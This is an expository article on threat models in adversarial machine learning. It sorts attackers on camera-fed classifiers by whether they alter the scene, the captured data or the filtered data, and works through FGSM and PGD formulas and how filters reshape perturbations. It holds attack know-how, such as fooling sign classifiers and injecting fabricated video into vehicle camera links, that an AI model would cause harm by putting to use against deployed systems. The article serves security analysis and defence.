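# Threat models for adversarial machine learning defined by access to the input path: filtered data, captured data and the scene before capture

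## How data travels from a scene to a model

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. Work in this field starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. When a system takes input from a camera or microphone, the signal travels from the physical scene through a sensor and several stages of software to the trained model. An attacker may be able to alter the signal at only one point on that path.

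Threat models defined by access to the input path concern a model that is already trained and in use. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack on such a model's inputs "evasion" and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the data or the model during training.

Papers on adversarial machine learning often use traffic signs as an example. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) traces a sign from the road through the sensor, digital processing and model to the car's action. *FAdeML* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) uses German road signs to test attacks that make a classifier label a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. An image of that stop sign goes through many changes before it reaches a classifier.

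### From the scene to raw data

Let s stand for the scene, which consists of the sign, the light falling on it and its surroundings. *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) divides a modern camera into a lens, an image sensor and an image signal processor (ISP), which turns sensor output into a colour picture. The lens and sensor together perform capture, written A.

Capture already alters the sign. Khan and Gauch (2025), in *Learning to Sense for Driving*, model it for a driving camera as a chain of operations, each with its own formula. The lens spreads the light from every point of the scene over several neighbouring pixels, so that the value at pixel p becomes

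I(p) = Σ_q s(q) · PSF(p − q),

a weighted sum over nearby points q. The weights form the point spread function (PSF), which is simply the shape of the lens's blur. Exposure then multiplies the whole image by one gain factor. A mosaic of colour filters covers the sensor, one filter per pixel, and each pixel records only the colour that its filter lets through. In the common Bayer pattern, green filters outnumber red ones, and blue ones, two to one.

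Random noise enters at this point. Shot noise arises because light comes in discrete photons, and its variance grows with brightness. Read noise comes from the electronics and does not depend on brightness. At the noise levels Khan and Gauch set in their simulation, a pixel of value 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.011. Two photographs of the same sign taken a moment apart therefore differ slightly in their pixel values. Finally, an analog-to-digital converter rounds each value to one of a fixed number of levels, between 1,024 (10 bits) and 16,384 (14 bits) (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, *Mobile Computational Photography*, 2021).

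The output, A(s), is raw data in the form of a single-channel mosaic. Wang and colleagues note that its values rise in proportion to the incoming light. The stop sign would look dark and chequered if this data were displayed without further processing.

### From raw data to the classifier

Preprocessing, written P, is everything done to captured data before it reaches the model. In many experiments, researchers start from finished colour images and so treat the image signal processor (ISP) as part of the camera. Strictly, the ISP belongs to P, because it works on data that the sensor has already produced. This distinction affects what an attacker with access to "the camera's data" can reach.

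In the sequence that Delbracio and colleagues describe, the ISP first subtracts the black level (the small positive value that a sensor outputs in complete darkness), fills in dead pixels from their neighbours and brightens the edges of the frame, where the lens delivers less light. It then performs demosaicing, which uses surrounding pixels to estimate the two colours that the filter blocked at each pixel, so two thirds of the colour values in the finished picture are estimates. White balance divides each colour channel by the estimated colour of the illumination, so that the sign's white letters come out white at both dusk and noon. The ISP next converts the colours from the sensor's own scale to a standard one. It then compresses the brightness range into 8 to 10 bits (tone mapping), reduces noise and applies gamma encoding, a curve that spaces brightness levels roughly as the eye perceives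 them. Resizing and JPEG compression often follow.

Tone mapping and gamma encoding also change the size of any alteration to the data. Going from 14 bits to 8 merges, on average, 64 raw levels into one, but the merging is uneven. If gamma encoding is treated as a power curve with exponent 1/2.2, a common approximation, raising a raw value from 0.01 to 0.02 moves the output by about 0.046, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.51 moves it by less than 0.007. The same change to the raw data is therefore about seven times as large in the output when made in deep shadow as when made at the brighter value.

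Some detail is lost on the way from the scene to the model. Li and Li (2026), in *FreqAdapt*, say that demosaicing blurs fine patterns and tone mapping loses shadow and highlight detail, and Wang and colleagues add that denoising can remove fine structure along with the noise. Both groups argue for detectors that work on raw data, so they have a reason to emphasise these losses. Li and Li's baselines suggest that the losses hardly matter in ordinary use. On five test sets, object detectors' mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, differed by no more than 0.3 points between finished colour images and raw data with only simple demosaicing. Fine detail matters more to an attacker, whose alterations may consist almost entirely of it.

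There is also no standard ISP. Delbracio and colleagues point out that many of the routines are proprietary and their order varies. They show noise reduction after tone mapping, whereas *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) puts it before white balance. An outsider can seldom write down a formula for a given camera's P.

After the ISP, the perception software usually processes the image further. Khalid and colleagues use a smoothing filter, which replaces each pixel with an average over its neighbourhood. This reduces speckle but also blurs the edges of the letters. Resizing then merges or drops pixels to fit the image of the sign to the fixed dimensions that the classifier accepts. The result goes into the input buffer, the memory that holds preprocessed data unchanged until the model reads it. Data in the buffer has already passed the last filter, so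 no later step will filter out anything an attacker writes there.

The trained model f takes the array from the buffer, computes a score for each class of sign and returns the class with the highest score. The whole journey fits in one expression, read from the inside out:

decision = f(P(A(s))).

In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) use the same construction for the later stages, composing an ISP with a classifier and attacking the pair as a single function. The same expression applies to a voice assistant, where s is a sound and A is a microphone with its converter.

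### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Write x for the original data, δ for the alteration (the perturbation) and x′ = x + δ for the result. Under the definition in Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, x′ counts as adversarial if the model misclassifies it and

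D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where D measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is the perturbation budget. The budget is there to protect the meaning of the picture. A small enough change leaves a stop sign a stop sign to any human, so a different answer from the model is an error and not a fair reading of a different image.

Image research mostly measures δ with one of these norms:

- ℓ0 counts the values that changed.
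- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Shifting every value by 0.01 produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, an ℓ2 size of about 0.55 and an ℓ0 size of 3,072. A sticker on the sign instead changes a few pixels by large amounts.

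A value for ε is incomplete without the point on the path where it applies. Carlini and colleagues observe that researchers commonly assume, often without saying so, that the attacker edits the model's input directly. This amounts to setting x = P(A(s)) and adding δ as the last step. A budget of 0.01 at that point is a different limit from a budget of 0.01 on the raw data, as the gamma arithmetic shows.

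Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a model that fails under such a limit will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. This inference needs care when P lies between the attacker and the model. Phan and colleagues point out that an image signal processor (ISP) can destroy or amplify an adversarial pattern, so a model's weakness to changes at its input does not establish what an attacker earlier in the path can achieve.

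### Two standard ways to compute a perturbation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear score to explain why a change of 0.01 per value can fool a model. Let the score be w · x, where x is the input and w has one weight for each input value. A perturbation δ changes the score by w · δ. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the score shifts by ε · m · n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. For the 3,072-value image, weights of average size 0.1 and a step of 0.01 give a shift of about 3. The contributions from random noise of the same size mostly cancel. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

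The trick in its general form is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small; it is high when a model with parameters θ scores the correct label y poorly. The gradient of L with respect to x gives, for every input value, the direction that raises the loss. The attacker computes this gradient once, keeps only the signs and spends the entire budget in one step:

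x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label that the image classifier GoogLeNet gave a photograph by shifting pixel values by ε = 0.007. On that network's numerical scale, this shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. When they used a much larger ε of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

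Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many small steps. The update in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) is, with the gradient taken afresh at each step,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The index t counts the steps, α is the step size, and the projection Π brings the result back inside the budget if a step overshoots it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, Π clips each value to within ε of its original value. Phan and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget and also clip to the range of valid pixel values. To steer the model towards a particular wrong label, they compute the loss for that label and subtract the step instead of adding it. PGD is a stronger attack than FGSM, which relies on a direction that may hold only near the original input, but PGD requires a gradient computation at every step.

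Both formulas require a gradient with respect to the data that the attacker changes. When the attacker applies δ before P, the gradient must also pass back through P, and a hardware ISP does not provide that gradient.

### Goal, knowledge and capability

A success rate for any of these attacks means little by itself. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing such rates across different threat models or objectives. Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

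The attacker's goal is a condition on the model's output. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines an untargeted attack by f(x′) ≠ y, any wrong answer, and a targeted attack by f(x′) = y*, a wrong answer the attacker chooses. Making the car misread the stop sign in any way is untargeted, while making it read the sign as 60 km/h is targeted. The targeted attack is at least as hard because it also achieves the untargeted goal.

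NIST classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker has full knowledge, because the design of a defence rarely stays secret. When the path has several components, an attacker can also know more about some than others. For example, Phan and colleagues compute gradients through the classifier but treat the ISP in front of it as a black box.

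Capability is what the attacker can do. NIST lists six kinds, and evasion attacks use the one called "testing data control", the ability to add perturbations to the inputs of a deployed model. The entry does not specify where on the input path the attacker adds them.

Reading a model's parameters and changing its input are different abilities, though both can be called access. Khalid, Hanif and Shafique (2021), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks*, define a white-box attacker as one with "full access" to the trained network, which here means the ability to read its parameters. An attacker could get this by extracting a sign classifier from a phone app, which Papernot and colleagues consider realistic because developers ship compressed models to phones. The attacker could then compute gradients exactly, but might still be able to attack a passing car only by putting stickers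 on a road sign. Malware on the car's computer, however, might be able to overwrite the input buffer even if its author has never seen the model's weights.

Papernot and colleagues classified published attacks by the attacker's access separately from the attacker's knowledge of the model, listing "through pipeline only" access under both white-box and black-box knowledge. One of their examples is an experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, who printed FGSM images, photographed the printouts and found that an object classifier still misclassified them. Two years later, Khalid and colleagues defined their threat models by the attacker's location, placing the attacker after the noise filter, between capture and the filter, or in front of the sensor.

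## Three attackers defined by what they can change

Khalid and colleagues circulated *FAdeML* in 2018 and presented it at a conference on electronic design in 2019. They complained that most work on adversarial examples had ignored the noise filters that commonly sit in front of a classifier. A filter matters only to an attacker who makes changes ahead of it, so they sorted attackers by what each can reach:

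- **Threat Model I:** the attacker has access to the noise filter's output.
- **Threat Model II:** the attacker can only manipulate data before acquisition, which for a camera means changing the scene.
- **Threat Model III:** the attacker cannot reach the filter but can perturb data that the sensor has already acquired.

The numbers do not follow the path. Data passes the position of Model II first, then that of Model III, then that of Model I. Descriptive names are easier to keep apart: the pre-capture attacker (II), the captured-data attacker (III) and the filtered-data attacker (I). With A for capture, P for preprocessing and f for the model, the three produce these decisions:

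- pre-capture: f(P(A(s′)))
- captured-data: f(P(A(s) + δ))
- filtered-data: f(P(A(s)) + δ)

Here s′ is the altered scene, written without a plus sign because a sticker covers part of what the camera would have seen. The two δs are different objects and may not contain the same number of values, since the image can be resized between the points where they are added.

| Attacker | Point of change | Access needed | Processing the change must survive |
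|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-capture (Model II) | The scene, or the light on its way to the sensor | Physical access to the object, its surroundings or the front of the camera | Capture and all preprocessing |
| Captured-data (Model III) | Between the sensor and the filter | Control of the camera or its data link, or the right to supply the file | All preprocessing after that point |
| Filtered-data (Model I) | Between the filter and the model | Control of data inside the perception software | None |

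An attacker who acts later in the input path can give the model more kinds of image. Suppose P is a filter that replaces every pixel with the average of the 3-by-3 block around it. This filter cannot output a single white pixel on a black background. A fully white output pixel needs nine white inputs, and six of those are also averaged into the pixel next to it, so that pixel would be at least two-thirds white. Only the filtered-data attacker can therefore give the model the isolated white pixel. That attacker can also produce any image the captured-data attacker can, by writing the filter's output directly.

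This ranking assumes that attackers can write any values they choose. It can fail when each attacker has a perturbation budget that applies at the point where they make changes. Under the gamma curve used earlier, a change of 0.01 to raw data in deep shadow becomes a change of about 0.046 in the finished image, which is more than a filtered-data attacker with a budget of 0.01 could add.

### What the definitions leave open

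Khalid and colleagues describe both the filtered-data and the captured-data attacker as making the change "before storing" the data in the input buffer. Read strictly, neither definition lets the attacker write to the buffer itself. For the filtered-data attacker, the model receives P(A(s)) + δ whether the change is made before or after storage, because no processing happens between the filter's output and the buffer. But the attacker needs different access in each case. Changing data on its way to the buffer requires control of the program that moves it, while changing data already in the buffer requires writing to that memory in the short interval before the model reads it. It makes sense to count an attacker who writes to the buffer as a filtered-data attacker, because the filter cannot alter the change.

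The phrase "before storing" is even less helpful for the captured-data attacker. Filtering also happens before storage, so the phrase fits a change made either before or after the filter. The other half of the definition says that the attacker cannot reach the filter, but this places the change before the filter only if the attacker cannot reach the filter's output either.

"Access" to the filter is as ambiguous as "access" to the model. It can mean reading the filter's output, changing that output, or knowing how the filter works.

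*FAdeML* separates knowledge of the filter from write access. Its attack accounts for the filter when computing a perturbation that has to pass through it. An attacker who "cannot reach" the filter may therefore know exactly what it does. Someone who obtained a log of filtered frames could study the filter's effects but not alter any pixels.

An attacker may also be able to change the input without being able to read it in time. Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, study an attacker on a car's internal network who injects fake stop signs into the camera's video. This attacker can copy the previous frame, edit part of it and insert the result into the current one, but cannot intercept the current frame, edit it and send it on in time. Standard attacks such as PGD compute δ for one particular image x, which requires having x before the model receives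 it. An attacker with write access to a live stream may never have x that early.

*Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (Khalid et al., 2021) gives the usual definition of a black-box attacker as one who has access only to the network's input and output. Taken literally, this definition puts a supposedly weak attacker at the most privileged point on the path, because the network's input is the filtered data. An outsider who submits photographs to a complete product and sees the labels is also commonly called a black-box attacker, but that person queries f and P together. A usable threat model therefore has to state separately where the attacker writes, where the attacker reads and which components the attacker knows.

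### The two-model version

In the same 2021 paper, Khalid and colleagues cut the scheme to two attackers. This revision came about two years after *FAdeML* first circulated, since Khalid and Shafique list the paper as a 2020 conference paper in *Hardware and Software Techniques for Securing Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*. In "Attack Model I", the attacker has access to the output of the preprocessing filters, and in "Attack Model II", to their input. Khalid and colleagues consider the first kind of access very difficult to get in practice. Their more realistic case is a compromised camera that generates adversarial noise and adds it to its own images.

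The meaning of "Model II" changed between 2018 and 2021. In 2018 it meant an attacker who could only alter what the camera sees. The 2021 example is a hacked camera, which would have been Model III under the 2018 scheme. A reference to "Model II" without a year is therefore ambiguous.

Merging the two positions ignores the effects of capture. A sticker's pattern has to survive lens blur, exposure, sensor noise and changes of viewing distance, while a compromised camera can add δ after all of these. Merging is reasonable if the only question is whether a filter will act on the perturbation, since it acts on both. The 2021 paper does not separate the two cases. It requires the noise to be large enough for the camera to pick up and robust to environmental changes. These conditions make sense for a pattern in front of the lens, but a camera that adds noise to its own output doesn't have to meet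 either. In the experiments that accompany the definition, the noise passes only through smoothing filters before reaching the network, so the results are relevant to the captured-data attacker but provide little evidence about stickers.

Khalid and colleagues also list six parameters of a threat model in this paper:

- the attacker's knowledge
- the attacker's goal
- whether the attacker optimises the attack once or repeatedly
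- whether the attack causes false positives or false negatives
- whether it targets training, inference or hardware
- which datasets the attacker can use

The list omits the attacker's position relative to the filter, which comes up only later, in a discussion of practical implications. Someone could fill in all six entries and still not know whether the perturbation has to pass through a filter.

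### Other ways of dividing attackers

Papernot and colleagues had already counted the model's output as part of the attack surface in 2016. An attacker who can change that output from "stop sign" to "60 km/h" does not need an adversarial example. None of the three positions in *FAdeML* covers this case, because all of them are on the input side.

Papernot and colleagues divide attacks on inputs into direct and indirect manipulation. In a direct attack, the adversary alters the values that the model processes, as the filtered-data attacker does. In an indirect attack, the perturbation has to survive the processing that comes before the model. They describe indirect attacks as taking place in the physical domain, and one of their examples is a pair of printed spectacle frames that Sharif and colleagues used to make a face recognition system misidentify the wearer. The captured-data attacker,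 who edits a camera's digital output before filtering, meets the definition of an indirect attacker but does not resemble these examples.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the NIST taxonomy, is less useful on this point. Apart from one capability, testing data control, it classifies evasion attacks mainly by what the attacker knows. It lists physically feasible attacks, such as the spectacle frames and the black and white stickers on road signs, under white-box evasion. This makes access a subtopic of knowledge, although someone who puts a sticker on a sign may know a great deal about the model or nothing at all.

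Scope is part of the explanation, because Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Breaking into a car's computer to reach the filtered data would be a platform attack, while perturbing that data once inside is evasion. The two steps therefore belong to different literatures, and researchers in either one have little reason to examine what the filter does.

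Research on driving and robotics tends to sort attacks by medium. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) distinguishes attacks that perturb pixel values from those that manipulate real-world signals such as road signs. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (2025) makes the same distinction and describes the digital attacker as free to alter an image pixel by pixel. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) uses three categories. Digital attacks add perturbations directly to the input images, physical attacks modify or create objects in the environment, and physics-based attacks use sound or electromagnetic waves to exploit hardware weaknesses.

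Each of these divisions groups the captured-data and filtered-data attackers as "digital", which hides the distinction that *FAdeML* introduced. If a paper reports a successful digital attack, the reader still has to find out whether the altered data passed through a filter before reaching the model. The physics-based category does have the advantage of covering signal injection, which fits the 2018 scheme badly because it disturbs the sensor or its wiring instead of the scene or the stored data.

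*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) divides physical attacks on cameras further. Scene-side attacks change what the camera looks at, active optical attacks send light into it while it is running, and camera-side attacks alter its front end. The paper's example of a camera-side attack is a small scratch on the front optical element, which turns a bright light in the scene into a streak and distorts the car's depth estimate. The attacker needs unattended access to the vehicle only once. The scratch then affects that car wherever it goes, unlike a sticker on a sign, which stays in one place but may affect many cars. *FAdeML* groups both attacks together as changes before acquisition.

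Attackers who change captured data get little attention in this literature. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers and lists 34 kinds of attack, all of which start with a physical object or signal. It excludes network attacks on connected vehicles, which is sensible for a survey of sensors, but its table does not include an intruder who edits frames between the camera and the computer.

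### What each position costs

None of these schemes can rank the positions by difficulty for every deployment, because the difficulty depends on how the model is deployed. For example, a user of a web service that labels photographs can edit a picture's pixels and upload the file, which the service then decodes, resizes and perhaps filters before the model receives it. This user is in the captured-data position, because they change the data after capture and before the service's preprocessing, and they don't need to break into anything. The file may never have come from a sensor, and the service usually cannot tell whether it came from a camera.

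An attacker can fool a hosted model with only the access that any customer has. Papernot and colleagues describe an attack in which the adversary submits inputs to a remote model, trains a substitute on the labels it returns and computes adversarial examples on the substitute. A network trained by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, misclassified 84.24% of these examples, and a model trained by Amazon misclassified 96% in a follow-up. The attackers did not have the architecture, the parameters or the training data.

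An uploaded photograph has usually already passed through the image signal processor in the user's phone. The service then preprocesses it again, and an attacker who uploads the photograph can alter it between these two stages. The alteration skips the phone's demosaicing and tone mapping, but it still has to work after the service resizes and filters the image. "Before preprocessing" therefore has to mean before the preprocessing that the defender controls.

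The operator can also move the boundary, perhaps unintentionally. If the service's app resized and filtered pictures on the phone and sent the finished array, a user who modified the app would become a filtered-data attacker. If the app accepted only live pictures from the phone's camera, an ordinary user could change only the scene in front of it. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its verification steps in the second half of 2020. People used masks, deepfakes, and images or videos of others. A mask is a pre-capture attack. So is a deepfake shown to the camera on a screen, but a deepfake that replaces the camera's feed is a captured-data attack.

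Replacing the feed is not always hard for someone who owns the device. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes MIPI CSI-2, the standard that typically links an image sensor to the image signal processor. Commercially available adapters convert a computer's HDMI output into a valid signal for this link. Anyone who connects one to the device's motherboard can feed in fabricated video, which the device accepts as coming from its own sensor. A fraudster can do this at home with their own phone, but would first have to get into a stranger's car to do it there.

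Peri and Wool instead assume a remote attacker who exploits a flaw in one of the car's electronic control units and uses it to get between the camera and the driver-assistance computer on the in-vehicle network. In their test car, a KIA Niro with an experimental driver-assistance system, the camera sent uncompressed raw frames over this network, so the attacker's changes came before demosaicing. They ran the attack from the computer connected to the camera, without breaking into a control unit. They assumed that an attacker had already done so and that the connection had no cryptographic protection. Their experiment is therefore good evidence of what an attacker could do from this position, but weak evidence of how easily one could get there.

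They nevertheless consider the network route easier than an attack from outside the car. They assume the attacker is a thief who wants a particular vehicle to stop safely, and an outside attack would require special equipment at planned places along its route. A vandal who wants to confuse cars, and doesn't care which ones, might well prefer the sticker.

Sometimes an attacker needs no extra access to change the scene before capture. Papernot and colleagues' other example of a pipeline is a network intrusion detector, which collects traffic and extracts features from it. The "scene" here is the traffic, and an intruder necessarily produces some of it. Phishing is similar, because the criminal designs the page that the detector will examine. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the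 detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without computing any gradients.

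## What a filter does to a perturbation

A filter is linear if every output value is a weighted sum of input values. Averaging is linear, and so is most resizing, which Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, write as multiplication by a fixed matrix. Let H be the matrix of such a filter and x the captured data. If an attacker adds δ before the filter, the model receives

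H(x + δ) = Hx + Hδ.

Applying a linear filter H to an image x with an added perturbation δ gives Hx + Hδ, the ordinary filtered image plus a filtered perturbation. If a filtered-data attacker adds the same δ after the filter, the model receives δ unchanged.

### Which patterns pass through an average

One example is a filter that replaces each value in a row of six pixels with the mean of that value and its two neighbours. The first and last pixels count as neighbours, which avoids special rules at the ends and makes the filter "circular". The table shows its effect on four patterns, from smooth to fine.

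| Pattern added before the filter | Pattern after the filter | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1 | 4/3, 2/3, −2/3, −4/3, −2/3, 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3, −1/3, 1/3 | −1/3 |

The patterns are waves with 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles around the ring. The filter multiplies a wave with k cycles by (1 + 2 cos(2πk/6))/3 without changing its shape. Any other pattern is a sum of such waves, so these factors describe the filter completely. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how network designers use the same property of circular filters to control a layer one frequency at a time.

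Smooth patterns pass through the filter nearly unchanged because neighbouring values are similar, so their mean is close to each of them. In the alternating pattern, every raised pixel has two lowered neighbours that outweigh it, so the filtered pattern is a third of the original size and has the opposite sign. Independent random noise, such as sensor noise, shrinks less, with its standard deviation falling to 1/√3 (about 58%) of its original value.

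The sign does not always flip. In a two-dimensional image, a 3-by-3 average multiplies one-pixel stripes by −1/3 but a checkerboard by +1/9, because each block contains five squares of the centre's shade and four of the other. Averaging is also a crude way to remove fine detail, since the three-point average removes the two-cycle wave but lets through a third of the finer three-cycle wave. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) uses a low-pass filter that passes everything below a chosen frequency and removes everything above it.

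### A worked example

Suppose a model computes a score w · z from six filtered values z, with weights

w = (3, −1, 3, −1, 3, −1).

An attacker wants to raise the score and may change each value by at most ε. A filtered-data attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers the rest, so δ = ε(1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1). The score changes by

w · δ = ε(3 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 12ε.

A captured-data attacker who adds the same pattern before the three-point average gets a very different result. The model receives Hδ = (ε/3)(−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1), and the score changes by

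w · Hδ = (ε/3)(−3 − 1 − 3 − 1 − 3 − 1) = −4ε.

The perturbation now pushes the score the wrong way. Reversing the pattern would give +4ε, but an attacker who knows the filter has a better option. Raising every value by ε produces a constant pattern, which the average leaves unchanged, and the score rises by

ε(3 − 1 + 3 − 1 + 3 − 1) = 6ε.

General formulas confirm that 12ε and 6ε are the best possible results at the two positions. After the filter, no term wᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|wᵢ|, and the sign rule that Goodfellow and colleagues use for linear scores reaches this limit at every value. The largest total is therefore

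ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For logistic regression, a linear model, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) reaches this worst case exactly.

Before the filter, the score changes by w · (Hδ), which equals (Hᵀw) · δ. The transpose Hᵀ collects, for each captured value, the weights of all the outputs that it influences. The second captured value contributes a third of itself to outputs one, two and three, so its effective weight is (3 − 1 + 3)/3 = 5/3. The first contributes to outputs six, one and two, with an effective weight of (−1 + 3 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Repeating this around the ring gives

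Hᵀw = (1/3, 5/3, 1/3, 5/3, 1/3, 5/3).

The earlier argument applies with Hᵀw in place of w, so the largest possible increase is

ε‖Hᵀw‖₁ = 6ε.

Half of the original weights were negative, but all the effective weights are positive, so the best attack before the filter raises every value.

### From a linear score to a network

For a neural network, the gradient g of the loss at the model's input takes the place of w. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to captured data is Hᵀg. FGSM therefore adds ε · sign(g) to filtered data but should add ε · sign(Hᵀg) to captured data. The signs can differ at many pixels, as they do in the example.

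The formulas are only approximate for a network, because g changes as the input changes. The factors for the filter are still exact, but how the network responds to the pattern that gets through is uncertain. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which contradicts the assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation.

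Averaging weakens an attack most when the model is sensitive mainly to fine patterns. According to Khalid and colleagues, the attacks that their smoothing filters neutralised failed because they depend on sharp changes between pixels.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found similar behaviour in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They removed more and more fine detail from 1,000 images and measured how far CLIP's internal representation of each image moved. The representations moved gradually for clean images and images with random noise, but abruptly for adversarial images, even when the attack had changed no pixel value by more than 1/255. When they restricted attacks to smooth patterns, the attacks needed a budget of about 16/255 to do as much damage as fine patterns did with 2/255.

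*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) found no such difference in a vision-language model. On 400 images, with a budget of 8/255, projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded on 79.0% when restricted to smooth patterns, 82.3% when restricted to fine ones and 81.3% when unrestricted. Unrestricted PGD could have used any of the fine patterns, so its slightly lower score than the fine-only attack reflects an imperfect search, and gaps of a point or so mean little. The two studies may not conflict, because Nie and colleagues compared the budgets needed for equal damage, whereas Wani and colleagues used one fairly large budget, at which either kind of pattern may be enough.

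Smoothing gives little protection against an attacker who can make larger changes to the input. Guo (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, noted that many defences remove fine detail and proposed searching among smooth perturbations to get past them. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) reported that smooth perturbations worked well against leading defended image classifiers, but that people could see them at 16/255. That visibility may not matter to an attacker who uploads a file that nobody will look at.

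### Which inputs each attacker can produce

Leave budgets aside for a moment and consider every array that an attacker could make the model receive. With A for capture and P for preprocessing, as before, the three reachable sets are:

- **Pre-capture:** all P(A(s′)), where s′ is a scene the attacker can physically create.
- **Captured-data:** all P(x′), where x′ is any array in the camera's output format.
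- **Filtered-data:** all z, where z is any array in the model's input format.

Each set contains the one before it, because an attacker later in the path can directly write whatever the earlier stages would have produced. This holds even if P is nonlinear.

The six-pixel ring shows how much smaller the captured-data set can be. After the three-point average, outputs one and four together use each of the six inputs exactly once, so they add up to a third of the total. So do outputs two and five, and outputs three and six. Every array that leaves the filter therefore satisfies

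z₁ + z₄ = z₂ + z₅ = z₃ + z₆.

A filtered-data attacker who raises only z₁ breaks this rule and gives the model an array that no captured data could have produced. A captured-data attacker can produce some other arrays, but only with a larger perturbation. For example, to deliver an alternating pattern of size ε, the attacker must add the reversed pattern at size 3ε. For resizing, Sitawarin and colleagues give a formula for the smallest change to the original image, in ℓ2 length, that produces a chosen resized image.

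The nesting assumes a single input path. If a car compares images from two cameras, a sticker on a stop sign changes both images, while an attacker who has compromised one camera can change only that camera's image.

### How budgets change the order

Now give the captured-data and filtered-data attackers the same budget ε, each measured where that attacker makes the change. Their reachable sets become

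C(ε) = {P(x + δ) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε} and F(ε) = {P(x) + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε}.

Whether F(ε) still contains C(ε) depends on how much P can enlarge a change. The Lipschitz constant L, or worst-case gain, is the smallest number for which

‖P(x) − P(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. A change of size ε before P then has a size of at most Lε after it, so F(Lε) always contains C(ε). If L is 1 or less, F(ε) does too.

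For a linear filter under an ℓ∞ budget, L is the largest sum of absolute weights used to compute any one output. The three-point average has three weights of 1/3, so L = 1 and the order holds.

A contrast stretch lets a captured-data attacker change the filtered image more than a filtered-data attacker with the same ε can. Suppose P(x) = 2x − 0.5, which spreads the values from 0.25 to 0.75 over the range from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.01, a captured-data attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, and the stretch turns this into a rise from 0.50 to 0.52. A filtered-data attacker can raise the pixel only to 0.51. With the weights from the worked example and no averaging, the captured-data attacker can raise the score by 24ε and the filtered-data attacker by 12ε.

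A filter can amplify fine patterns without changing overall brightness. For example, a sharpening filter that triples each value and subtracts both neighbours leaves a constant pattern unchanged but multiplies an alternating pattern by 5. With this filter, the captured-data attacker can raise the example score by 60ε.

As Brau and colleagues explain, multiplying the gains of successive preprocessing steps gives a quick upper limit on their combined gain, though the limit can be loose. For sharpening followed by the three-point average, the limit is 5 × 1 = 5, but combining the two filters into one and adding up its absolute weights gives a gain of 7/3.

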